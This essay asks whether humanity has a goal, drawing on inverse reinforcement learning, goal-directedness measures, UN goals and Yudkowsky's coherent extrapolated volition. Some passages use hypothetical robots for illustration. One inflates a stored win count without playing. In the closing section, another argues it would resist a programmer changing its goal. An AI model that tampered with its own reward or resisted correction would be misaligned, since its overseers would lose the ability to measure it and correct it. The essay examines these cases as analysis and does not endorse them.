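Humanity has no charter that sets out a goal, but an observer can study its conduct. Suppose an astronomer on another planet has a record of everything people have done but no access to anything they say. She can see that they clear forests for farmland and burn coal. If humanity has a goal, she might hope to infer it from this record, as a driver infers that someone walking up to a crossing means to cross.

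Korinek and Balwit describe why this might work. If we know an agent's goals and situation, we can predict its actions, and they say we can also infer its goals from its actions. Inferring goals is much harder than predicting actions.

### Working back from behaviour to a goal

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function* that scores what happens, and an AI system learns a *policy* (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns a high total score. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from the policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and suggested using it to find out what a natural system is optimising.

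Too many rewards fit the same behavior. If the reward is the same whatever happens, every policy is optimal, so the outsider's record fits a humanity that is indifferent to everything. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls some of these solutions "just silly", and researchers add requirements to exclude them. One is to prefer a reward under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. Another approach assumes that the agent makes random mistakes, but makes them less often when they would lose more reward. Maximum-entropy methods use this assumption, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes them as the most popular at the time.

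More observation also helps with some of the ambiguity. If a man walks to the same café every morning, he may want the coffee or the company, and we can find out by watching what he does when the coffee machine breaks. But this works only if we can assume he is reasonably good at getting what he wants.

### One record, opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both the reward and the *planner*, their term for whatever turns the reward into behaviour. They show that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

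Suppose a chess player wins every game. She may want to win and choose the best moves, or she may want to lose but be so bad at it that she always picks the move least likely to make her lose. Both explanations predict every move she makes, so watching more games won't show which goal she has.

Scientists usually choose the simpler of two theories that fit the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. In a program that describes the player who wants to win, a programmer could put a minus sign in front of her reward and another in front of her planner, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward instead of the highest. The two minus signs cancel, so her moves stay the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

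Some useless explanations are probably simpler than the true one. One could list the player's moves and give her no goal, and another could make those exact moves her goal. An explanation we would find reasonable has to specify which of her moves were mistakes and how bad they were, which takes more information. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless explanations are about as short as any explanation can be, and argue less formally that the reasonable one is longer.

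They conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as a sensible choice, and that behaviour alone can't supply these. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. When a man drops a cup, for example, we assume he didn't want it to break.

We can dismiss the player who wants to lose as absurd because we know how people come to play chess. They take up the game hoping to win, and their teachers correct their mistakes. The outsider has no similar knowledge about humanity, because nobody designed it and she has never seen another one. People also disagree about which of humanity's actions are mistakes. Ord treats our low spending on existential risk as imprudence, while someone else might say that humanity cares little about its distant future and is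 spending about the right amount.

### Three explanations of burning coal

Governments have known for decades that burning coal warms the planet, and the world still burns billions of tonnes a year. Perhaps humanity wants energy and is indifferent to the climate. Perhaps it wants a stable climate too, but is impatient. Or perhaps humanity has no goal, and the burning is an equilibrium among countries that each have their own.

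To see how alike these can look, suppose the world consists of ten identical countries, and each can burn one load of coal. Burning a load gives that country energy worth 3 now, but in fifty years it causes damage worth 10, spread evenly so that each of the ten countries loses 1.

A humanity that wants only energy gains 3 from each load, so it burns them all. An impatient humanity might count harm fifty years away at a fifth of its size. The damage of 10 then counts as 2, which is less than 3, so it also burns every load. If humanity is only a set of separate countries, even perfectly patient ones will burn every load, because each gains 3 and counts only its own loss of 1.

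The outsider would see the same smoke in all three cases. She would learn nothing from waiting for solar power to become cheap either, because all three explanations predict that people will then switch. She needs to change when the damage arrives, or who suffers it:

| Explanation | As things are | Damage comes at once | All the damage falls on the country that burns, in fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
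| Humanity wants energy | burns | burns | burns |
| Humanity wants a stable climate but is impatient | burns | stops | burns |
| Separate countries, no shared goal | burns | burns | stops |

An observer can identify the impatient agent by making the damage happen sooner, because that agent then compares a loss of 10 with a gain of 3. To identify the separate countries, the observer can make each country bear the damage it causes. Each country then loses 10 to gain 3, but a single agent has no reason to behave differently, because humanity's total gain and loss are unchanged.

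The countries might also be impatient, with each counting its own future damage of 10 as only 2. They would then keep burning if the outsider made only one of the changes, but stop if the outsider made both. A humanity that wanted only energy would keep burning even after both changes.

Nobody can rearrange the climate like this, but coal smoke is a rough substitute because it does much of its damage quickly and near where the coal is burned, which is like making both changes at once. After smog killed thousands of people in London in December 1952, Britain restricted smoke in the Clean Air Act of 1956. China cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by more than half in the 2010s while still burning enormous amounts of coal. These responses are evidence against the idea that humanity wants only energy, but they don't show whether it tolerates climate damage because it is impatient or because it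 is divided.

The ozone treaty's trade limits helped to bring in reluctant countries, and they came closer to changing only who bears the cost. A single agent wouldn't have needed these limits, so the evidence favours the view that countries act as separate agents. However, the ozone case involved different gases and cheaper substitutes.

### The economists' representative agent

Economists often model millions of consumers as a *representative agent*, one imaginary person whose choices match everyone's choices added together. This makes the models much easier to solve. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that the device "deserves a decent burial".

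One of his objections is that a group of consistent people may not itself be consistent. Theorems from the 1970s show that very little of what economists assume about one person's demand carries over to total demand. A group may buy one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, and later buy the second when it could have afforded the first. Kirman and a colleague found in 1986 that this can happen even if everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income.

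In other cases the total does look like one person's choices, but that person wants what everyone she represents rejects. Kirman takes his example from the economist Michael Jerison. The same thing happens in a simpler example with made-up numbers. Jana and Karl buy only cheese and bread, and a loaf always costs £1:

| Year | Price of a cheese | Jana buys | Karl buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
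| 1 | £2 | 10 cheeses, 10 loaves | 10 cheeses, 10 loaves | 20 cheeses, 20 loaves |
| 2 | £3 | 5 cheeses, 16 loaves | 5 cheeses, 22 loaves | 10 cheeses, 38 loaves |
| 3 | £4 | 2 cheeses, 27 loaves | 2 cheeses, 27 loaves | 4 cheeses, 54 loaves |

An observer who sees only the last column might take it for one household's shopping. In year 1 the household spent £60 when it could have bought the year 2 shopping for £58, so it seems to prefer the year 1 shopping to the year 2 shopping. In year 2 it spent £68 when it could have bought the year 3 shopping for £66, so it seems to prefer the year 2 shopping to the year 3 shopping. A consistent household must therefore prefer the year 1 shopping to the year 3 shopping.

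Yet Jana and Karl may both prefer their year 3 shopping to their year 1 shopping. In year 1 they had £30 each and the year 3 shopping would have cost them £31 each, so neither of them turned it down. The observer wrongly combined two preferences that belong to different people. Only Jana could have afforded her year 2 shopping in year 1, and only Karl could have afforded his year 3 shopping in year 2.

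The outsider could make a similar mistake about coal. Like the five polluting countries, the ten coal-burning countries look like one agent that counts only a fraction of the damage. That agent would rather burn all ten loads than none, although burning them all leaves every country 7 worse off.

Impatience can also come from adding up people's utilities. Suppose a group of two, Lena and Milo, chooses this way between 10 units of benefit for each member now and 13 for each in a year. Each year of delay reduces a benefit's value by 10% for Lena and by 50% for Milo. Waiting is worth 11.7 to Lena and 6.5 to Milo, and the total of 18.2 is less than 20, so the group takes the benefit now. If the same choice is ten years away, Milo hardly cares about either option, so the group follows Lena's preference and plans to wait, but it will change its mind when the time comes.

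The outsider would see an agent that makes patient plans and then breaks them, although Lena would always wait and Milo never would. Jackson and Yariv find in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that one agent with the same kind of preferences as a group of people can represent them only if their preferences have a very special form.

Economists can usually keep modeling an economy as a single agent by giving that agent stranger preferences. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model economy of differing workers and then tried to explain its totals as one household's choices. The household needed tastes that kept changing or that economists would find implausible. Economists often get the same result when they fit one household to American data. Kirman describes a similar case, in which Americans' total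 spending is smoother than their income. Some economists tried to explain this by giving the imaginary consumer increasingly elaborate ways of forecasting. Another economist got much the same pattern from a model of ordinary savers of different ages.

If the outsider finds that only a very strange goal fits humanity's conduct, she should suspect that she is watching several agents. But a simple, orderly pattern isn't good evidence of a single agent. Kirman reports a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which total demand is well behaved because people's tastes differ widely. The result requires people to stay within their budgets, but not to maximise anything.

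### Is a system's purpose what it does?

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who theorised about how organisations control themselves, held that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (quoted in Harish, 2022, *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID*). He added that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do. By this standard, the outsider could infer humanity's purpose directly from her record of what it does.

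In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against the maxim on Astral Codex Ten, using examples of systems whose purpose differs from what they do. A cancer hospital may cure two thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. The Ukrainian army is trying to win its war even though the war is in a stalemate. New York's buses emit billions of pounds of carbon dioxide as a side effect of carrying passengers.

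Many readers defended Beer, and Alexander answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One reader thought the useful part of Beer's claim was the negative half, that a system's purpose can't be something it consistently fails to do. Alexander replied that Iran's intelligence service has consistently failed to keep Israeli agents out of the nuclear programme, yet we predict its conduct much better if we assume it is trying to. We would then expect it to question staff and intercept messages. Dennett's test of agency is whether assuming a goal improves our predictions in this way, and the example shows why we have to look at more than results.

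Another reader said Beer meant only that an outside observer must treat a system as a black box. Alexander thought this was a poor way to study societies. For example, President Biden banned sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The ban by itself is consistent with a wish to slow Chinese AI or a wish to protect the Chinese from bad chips. We rule out the second because we know what officials said and who lobbied them. Our outsider doesn't have that evidence.

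Aashish Reddy's reply, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, defends the weaker claim that a system's behaviour is often a useful guide to its purpose. This seems right for organisations with a stated purpose. If a civil service says it exists to innovate but promotes only cautious people, its conduct is the better guide. Beer spent his career with clients who defended failing systems by restating what the systems were for. But humanity has no official purpose to compare with its conduct, so we would have to use the maxim to determine which of humanity's many effects is its purpose.

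An observer can't infer humanity's goal from its actions alone, because an action can have many effects. Burning coal lights homes, warms the planet and fills lungs with soot. We can rule out some of these effects as goals by asking what people would do if they could have one without another. New York would still run buses if they were electric, but it wouldn't run diesel buses without passengers, so the exhaust is a side effect of transporting people. People also switch from coal to other sources of power when those are cheaper, so they aren't burning coal to warm the planet. This doesn't show that humanity has the goal of getting energy, since each person may want it only for themselves.

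Alexander makes this point about housing. A reader claimed that his government had raised housing prices on purpose to help owners. Alexander listed several groups whose separate efforts keep American prices high, including environmentalists, opponents of gentrification and residents who like quiet suburbs. He allows that it makes sense to speak of the "purpose" of a system that nobody designed and that has no people in it. Humanity meets only the first of these conditions, since it is made up of people with their own purposes.

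### Measuring goal-directedness

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) tried to turn Dennett's test into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They compare explaining a system as a *device*, which follows a rule for responding to each input, with explaining it as an *agent*, which does whatever best serves some goal. The observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of one half, then updates according to how well each predicts what the system does.

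They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could depend only on what was in front of the triangle and its last move, and an agent's possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation predicted its path about 940 times better than the device explanation. The device explanation predicted the path much better when the triangle ran in circles, and also did better when it followed the walls. A simple rule about turning was enough to explain the wall-following, though an observer might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

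The triangle could act imperfectly and still count as an agent. In one run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the test classed it as an agent because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all. In another run it abandoned one balloon for another. The test classed it as a device if an agent had to keep one goal throughout, but as an agent if an agent could occasionally switch. Humanity has pursued many things in its history, so we would also have to choose whether to allow for switching when judging whether it is an agent.

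Humanity also raises a problem that the triangle doesn't. Orseau and his colleagues assume that every system is either a device or an agent, so their test has no category for a crowd of agents with different goals. If the device rules were flexible enough to describe ten countries each burning coal for its own benefit, the test might classify humanity as a device. Otherwise, it might classify humanity as an agent that wants energy, because that was the better of two bad explanations.

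MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes or no. Their example is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and goes one way or the other. To score its behaviour against the goal of getting cheese, they consider mice of every level of skill, each behaving as randomly as that level allows. They pick the one that best predicts the real mouse, and measure how much better its predictions are than chance. If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also puts the chance at 80%, and the score is

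0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure scores perfect failure as highly as perfect success. This is a new form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If humanity chooses every year to burn coal, it gets the top score for wanting the energy and also for wanting a stable climate. MacDermott and his colleagues mention the remedy of giving a negative score to anything that does worse than chance. This relies on the normative assumption that a system usually gets closer to what it wants than it would by acting at random. That is sensible for mice, but the question about the climate is whether humanity wants something that it keeps failing to get.

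The measure also doesn't reliably separate final goals from instrumental ones. If an action affects one thing only through another, the intermediate thing always scores at least as high as the thing it leads to. For example, if burning coal makes people comfortable only by giving them energy, humanity will look at least as directed at energy as at comfort. We therefore can't tell from a high score for resource acquisition whether humanity wants resources for their own sake, or what else it might want them for.

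Later writers disagree about whether such measures are possible. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by observing a system's behaviour or by looking for goals inside it. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many interacting agents.

Others look for goals in how a system responds to disturbance. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses Francis Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it returns to the same state after being pushed away from it. A ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl also does this, so Heylighen limits the idea to systems that need a constant flow of energy, as living things do. Humanity would qualify. But its energy use recovered after the 2020 pandemic because millions of people went back to work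 and started travelling again, and an observer who measures only the recovery can't distinguish this from a single agent restoring its earlier state.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) suggests that a self-sustaining system's most basic goal is to keep existing, and that the system generates this goal itself instead of getting it from a designer. This would give humanity a goal that nobody had to choose. We would still have to show that the worldwide system maintains itself as a whole, and not only that the people, firms and states in it each maintain themselves.

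To apply any of these measures to humanity, we would have to define its actions. The triangle has four moves, but we could describe humanity's conduct in 2025 as one decision about coal or as billions of decisions about light switches. We would also have to choose which outcomes to score. MacDermott and his colleagues warn that a system can look aimless if we don't measure the thing it cares about, and that almost anything looks purposeful if we score it on its own actions.

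The test would need to allow for humanity being many agents, as the 2026 simulation of five countries did by modelling each country separately. We would also need to know what would have happened if humanity had acted differently. MacDermott and his colleagues can't calculate their score from observations alone, because they need to run other policies in the same environment. The simulation could test 1,500 changes to its citizens' wishes, but history contains only a few events like the ozone treaty, and many other things were changing during each one.

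## Attempts to write humanity's goal down

The astronomer's job would be much easier if humanity stated its goal. Omohundro's robot would write its goal down so that later changes didn't erase it. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. A stray mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, could leave it wanting to burn them. Humanity also keeps changing itself, through laws, schools and technology, and could lose a goal in the same way. If it has a goal, it therefore has the same reason as the robot to write it down.

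In *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a LessWrong user doubts that even a machine would do this. A system built from many small tricks might happen to make decisions that look purposeful, but the user sees no reason why it would try to stabilise its goals. The user suggests that people talk about finding out what they really want because they have a word for goals, and that we may be attributing that habit to machines.

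One commenter replied that an agent's own future design is among the easiest parts of the world for it to control. If it let its successor pursue something else, we would have to doubt that it had ever been steering towards the original goal. Another pointed out that an agent can pass on a goal without spelling it out, just as we can write down a large number without knowing its factors. The first commenter agreed. A honeybee colony passes on its way of life without spelling it out. The argument therefore gives an agent a good reason to preserve its goals, but a weaker reason to write them down.

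Humans also fit the theory awkwardly, and *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) lists "the messy case of human motivations" among four possible weaknesses in it. Humanity has the further problem that no part of it is responsible for inspecting the whole. Still, governments have tried more than once to state aims for everyone.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

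On 10 December 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, thirty articles on what every person is entitled to. Forty-eight governments voted for it and none against. Eight abstained: the Soviet Union and five other communist states, Saudi Arabia, and South Africa, which was then introducing apartheid. Much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. In 1993 representatives of 171 states reaffirmed the Declaration at a conference in Vienna.

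The agreement didn't extend to the reasons for the rights. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who contributed to a UNESCO inquiry into the basis of human rights, liked to repeat a colleague's explanation that people with opposed beliefs had agreed about the rights, "but on condition that no one asks us why". Catholics, liberals and Marxists could all accept a right to work while disagreeing about what makes work valuable.

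The reasons matter when two rights conflict. Suppose a newspaper discovers that a minister is an alcoholic. Article 19 protects the newspaper's freedom to publish, and Article 12 protects the minister's privacy and reputation. Article 29 lets governments limit rights to protect other people's rights, morality, public order and the general welfare, but it doesn't rank these. Two governments could both follow the Declaration and reach opposite decisions about whether to allow the story.

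The Declaration also isn't much like a final goal. It mostly lists what governments mustn't do to people and what they should provide, and it offers no guidance on, for example, whether humanity should settle other planets. It is closer to the extra line in the utility function that would stop Omohundro's robot from killing the roboticist. A long enough list of such lines might restrain humanity's drives without specifying the goal they serve.

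Governments have followed the Declaration in part. It had no means of enforcement, but it influenced many national constitutions, and most states have joined the two binding treaties of 1966 that grew out of it. Some of those states still torture prisoners. Where governments do respect rights, their own courts and voters are usually a large part of the reason.

### Seventeen goals without weights

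The Sustainable Development Goals look more like something an agent could pursue, because they describe a state of the world to bring about. All 193 members of the United Nations adopted them in 2015. The 17 goals include ending poverty and hunger, improving health and education, achieving gender equality, acting on climate change and promoting peace. They are divided into 169 targets, most of which governments promised to reach by 2030.

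The governments called the goals indivisible but didn't say how much of one to give up for another. One target is economic growth of at least 7% a year in the least developed countries, and others concern halting deforestation and preparing for climate change. A poor country that could clear a forest for farmland can't use the list to decide whether to do it, just as Greta and Hugo couldn't decide about their valley until someone fixed the weights. According to a United Nations meeting record, Argentina's delegate drew the natural conclusion that the goals aren't binding and each state may interpret them freely.

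Trend data exist for 139 of the targets. According to the United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), 36% of these are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly, and 15% have fallen below their 2015 levels. Global Issues' *‘The World Knows What Must Be Done’* (2026) covers an independent report that found only 16.5% of targets on track. The two figures are closer than they look because the UN's 36% includes targets making only moderate progress.

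Even the successes may owe little to the goals. The share of people with internet access rose from 40% to 74%, but this may be because people wanted phones and companies wanted to sell them. Foreign aid is a better test because it mainly benefits people outside the country that pays, so that country's own interests explain less of it. The United Nations' *With fewer than five years to 2030, a decisive final push* (2026) reports that aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest drop on record. This returned it to roughly its level in 2015, when the governments made their promise.

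Frank Biermann and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 after reviewing more than 3,000 studies. They found that the goals had changed how governments and companies talk but had much less effect on laws and budgets.

Statisticians track the Sustainable Development Goals through more than 200 indicators. Omohundro explains in his talk why relying on numbers can be risky. If a chess robot's goal is to maximize a count of its wins stored in its memory, it can raise the count without playing any chess. Similarly, a government could improve some of the indicators on paper, for instance by relaxing its definition of a skilled midwife.

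### The first government to renounce the goals

In March 2025 the United States voted against a resolution creating an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence because it reaffirmed the Sustainable Development Goals. *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena* (Besheer, 2025) quotes the American representative, Edward Heartney, telling the Assembly that his country "rejects and denounces" them. SDSN, a research network that works with the United Nations, gives more of his statement. He described the goals as "soft global governance" at odds with American sovereignty and said that globalist projects of this kind had lost at the ballot box. The resolution, *International Day of Peaceful Coexistence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), also reaffirmed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the American complaint was about the goals.

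AP's *In 2015, Obama committed the US to achieving UN global goals* calls the United States' renunciation of those goals one of the first by any country, and perhaps the very first. Later in the year it renounced them, the United States distanced itself in an *Explanation of vote* from wording in 16 draft resolutions on disarmament, partly because of references to the goals. Argentina has gone less far, disowning a reference to the goals in one resolution. Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026) reports that the vast majority of governments remain committed to the goals, while a small number, led by the United States, now actively oppose them.

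The United States had agreed to the goals, but it could disown them after an election and nobody could hold it to its promise, whereas a company director who loses a board vote still has to help carry out the company's plan. A robot writes its goal down for its own use, but a group that writes one down gives its members something definite to reject, when they might have gone on cooperating more easily under a vaguer promise.

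### An aim that most people share without knowing it

Writing an aim down can help a group by letting its members know what the others want, which a lone robot doesn't need. In 2024 Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, based on questions that the polling company Gallup put to almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Those countries produce 96% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

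Interviewers asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, and another 6% said they would give a smaller amount. The interviewers also asked people to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would give at least 1%. The average guess was 43, and people guessed too low in all 125 countries.

Andre and colleagues also found that people who expected more of their compatriots to give were themselves more willing to give. This may be because many people will do their share only if others do theirs, or because generous people assume everyone is generous.

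If the first explanation is right, people can share an aim without acting on it. Suppose a town of 100 people needs a flood wall, and 69 of them will pay towards it if they expect at least 50 people to pay. Each of them guesses that 43 will, so nobody pays, which makes even 43 look too high. Our astronomer would conclude that the town doesn't care about floods. If the local newspaper published a survey showing that 69 people were willing to pay on that condition, they would all pay, even though what they want hadn't changed.

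Respondents didn't have to pay anything, so 69% probably overstates how many actually would. Voters in Washington State rejected charges on carbon emissions in 2016 and 2018. People who want less warming also disagree about who should pay and how much. But people everywhere greatly underestimate others' willingness to pay, so humanity may well agree on more than its members think.

### What humanity would want

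Surveys record what people want now, including wants based on mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, suggested using what people *would* want without those mistakes. He was trying to decide what a machine far more intelligent than us should aim at. He thought no one, including himself, was wise enough to write the answer down, so he proposed that the machine work it out by studying humanity.

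Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction, but in a clear sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's *volition*. To extrapolate someone's volition is to predict what they would choose if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

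The last part deals with wishes that people disown. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If the machine finds that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. It also predicts how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", since people don't form their values in isolation.

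Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong. *Spread* means the machine can't predict what a person would come to want. *Muddle* means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today.

Wishes are *coherent* when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, without much muddle or spread, and no strong disagreement counters them. Yudkowsky says a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. If we multiplied numbers by strength, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much to win. That calculation needs a common scale for different people's wishes, which, as we found, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide.

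He also wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with it, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where people's wishes diverge, or depend on decisions humanity hasn't made yet, it should leave the options open and wait. And if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and do no harm.

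Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky partly withdrew them. He had come to think of the procedure as an *initial dynamic*, a way to find out what procedure humanity would prefer, which could then replace the first one. Requiring compromise on every change would hinder that replacement, because people would have to compromise even on how to remove the requirement.

Coherent extrapolated volition would therefore produce a goal for humanity rather than describe one it already has, provided that people's wishes converge when they learn more. Better information should narrow some disagreements, such as the one between Greta's and Hugo's estimates of the flood, but it wouldn't settle others, such as the chess club committee's dispute about its room. Nobody knows which kind matters more among eight billion people.

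People agree most easily on very general wishes, since nearly everyone prefers a good world to a bad one. But two people who mean opposite things by "good" will both accept that statement and still disagree about which policies to adopt. The machine has to look for agreement on wishes specific enough to act on, which is harder to find.

### Objections to extrapolation

Yudkowsky's readers worried most that a majority might wrong a minority. He conceded that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. One reader, Christian Rovner, thought some rights should hold whatever anyone else wants. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could learn about such rights only from people who believe in them, and that a programmer who wrote in a bill of rights would be imposing his own morality on everyone. He guessed that if he listed ten rights,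 he would get at least three wrong.

I think the reply is weaker than it sounds. Leaving a right out is also a choice, and a person who loses by it can't appeal to anyone. Yudkowsky does argue for starting with a collective decision, on the grounds that humanity could later choose to let each person go their own way, whereas people who began separately could never change the rules about how they affect one another. This is a good reason only if the majority would give up its power when it should.

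His main safeguard is a *Last Judge*, someone broad-minded who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or veto it. But a good future might look terrible to her. An American from 1800 would have found much of the America of 2000 shocking, including some of the improvements. The judge may prevent moral progress if she vetoes anything that horrifies her, but she is a poor safeguard if she has learned to distrust that reaction.

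Others worried about the influence of the programmers, who choose the starting procedure. Different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each of which people would endorse once they were living under it. Yudkowsky accepts this and suggests a test to limit the damage. Programmers should ask what advice they would give to people whose values they detest, such as al-Qaeda terrorists, if those people were building the same machine and sincerely feared getting it wrong. The programmers should then take that advice themselves. The terrorists would presumably tell an American programmer to consult the whole world, since they couldn't persuade him to consult only Muslims.

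He would let the programmers reject a result and try another starting procedure, but no more than about three times, because someone who could pick the best of sixteen results would be choosing the outcome herself.

Yudkowsky starts with the people alive today and lets them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. Future generations would matter only as far as the extrapolated wishes of the living include concern for them. That concern may be great, but humanity as Ord describes it, spanning all generations, would still have no vote of its own.

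### Humanity as an entity, and the "will of humanity"

Novikov (2022), in *Humanity as an entity*, thinks Yudkowsky fixed too much in advance. He proposes putting all of humanity's contradictory desires into one self-aware superintelligence and letting it work out what it wants. The superintelligence needn't start out coherent. If two people compete for the same thing, one part of it can support the first while another supports the second. It would extrapolate people's values only because they want it to, and only as far as they want. At some point they might prefer to learn at their own pace instead of receiving the values of a million years from now.

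When desires conflict, the machine uses its model of human values again to work out how people would want it to settle conflicts. Novikov calls this the recursion principle. A commenter doubted that a model would do better on questions about values than on the original questions. Novikov answered that a fixed rule for adding up values would be easy to abuse. People could alter their own minds to care intensely about one issue to get their way, and most of us wouldn't want a machine to reward that.

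That is a fair point about cheating, but asking again doesn't always help. The chess club's committee could vote on its rooms in three orders, each leading to a different room. If the members care only about the room, Ann, Ben and Cara will rank the orders just as they rank the rooms, and a vote on the orders will produce the same cycle. They could break the cycle if they also cared about fairness and agreed to toss a coin. Novikov admits that his machine needs some starting rule for resolving conflicts and that its initial design would affect where it ends up. Since Yudkowsky's procedure can also rewrite itself, the two proposals differ less than Novikov suggests.

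If such a machine worked, there would be an agent with a goal drawn from everyone's desires. Whether that agent would be humanity is less clear, and would depend on whether people kept shaping the machine's goal or had only supplied its starting point.

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, start from the present and want both institutions and machines to follow the "will of humanity". They define deliberative technology as tools that help large numbers of people think through a question and record their conclusions. They take from Thomas Hobbes the idea that a person's will is the last desire before action, and extend it to include the person's considered judgments about every possible future. The will of humanity is the set of everyone's wills, arranged as a matrix with one row per person.

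By this definition, humanity certainly has a will, but so does any group of people, such as the pedestrians on a street. The set can include all of the group's disagreements. Konya and colleagues mention the view that a collective will should include only judgments that are coherent or reached by deliberating together, but they don't require this. They also admit that their case for following the will of humanity seems to treat it as a monolith. To get a decision from the matrix, someone has to supply an *aggregation function*, a rule for turning all the rows into one answer, and they take no firm position on which rule is right.

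This is a large gap, because the rule can decide the outcome, as Arrow's theorem and the valley both showed. But the matrix could be useful without a rule. Andre and colleagues in effect filled in a small part of it by asking a sample of people one question, and those people hadn't known what the result would be. Konya and colleagues want the full version to be a public good, open to everyone. Governments could act on whatever nearly everyone agrees about and leave the rest to ordinary politics.

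### Guarding a goal and keeping it open

In *The Precipice*, Ord says he thinks we should first make ourselves safe from extinction and collapse, and then take as long as we need to decide what kind of future to aim for, before doing anything irreversible. He and the philosopher William MacAskill call this period the *long reflection*, and it might last for centuries. This is almost the opposite of what the chess robot does, which is to resist any change to its goal.

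One argument against permanently fixing humanity's goal is that people have often been wrong, and an agent that guards its present goal can't benefit from discovering that the goal was a mistake. Slavery seemed normal to most people for most of history, and if humanity had been able to fix its goal in 1700, it might have kept slavery for good. Yudkowsky asks which of our own habits will look as bad later.

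But an agent can protect a goal that includes finding out what to do. As a young man, Yudkowsky set out to design a goal that others could correct and that would survive the machine's changes to itself. A variation on the robot example, with invented numbers, shows why a goal can have both properties. Suppose the robot has 100 days and wants to play whichever of chess and checkers the roboticist concludes is the better game. He will need 20 days to think, and the robot believes there is a 60% chance he will choose chess. It can play 10 games a day, or 12 if it permanently rebuilds itself to play only chess or only checkers.

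If the robot rebuilds itself for chess at once, it will play 1,200 games, with a 60% chance that chess is the right game, so it expects 720 worthwhile games. If it waits, it can play 200 games of chess in the meantime, worth 120 on average, and then rebuild itself for the right game and play 960 more, for an expected total of 1,080. The robot should therefore wait unless it is more than 96% sure that the answer will be chess.

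This robot still protects its goal. If an impatient programmer wanted to delete the question and make it play chess forever, the robot would have a strong reason to resist, because judged by its present goal it would lose 360 worthwhile games. It also has a reason to keep the roboticist alive and thinking clearly, and to stop anyone from bribing or drugging him, though it has no preference about what he concludes.

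So the two ideas are compatible for an agent whose goal is to act on the result of honest reflection. Such an agent protects the way it reaches an answer. It must be able to tell honest reflection from interference, which is the difficulty in Omohundro's arsonist example and in Novikov's example of people who alter their own minds. It must also keep some of its rules fixed, at least for now. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, since we may have to make some institutions and ideas permanent to keep values from becoming permanent too early. Even Yudkowsky, who refused to write a bill of rights, guessed that humanity would choose one and might bind its descendants to it forever.

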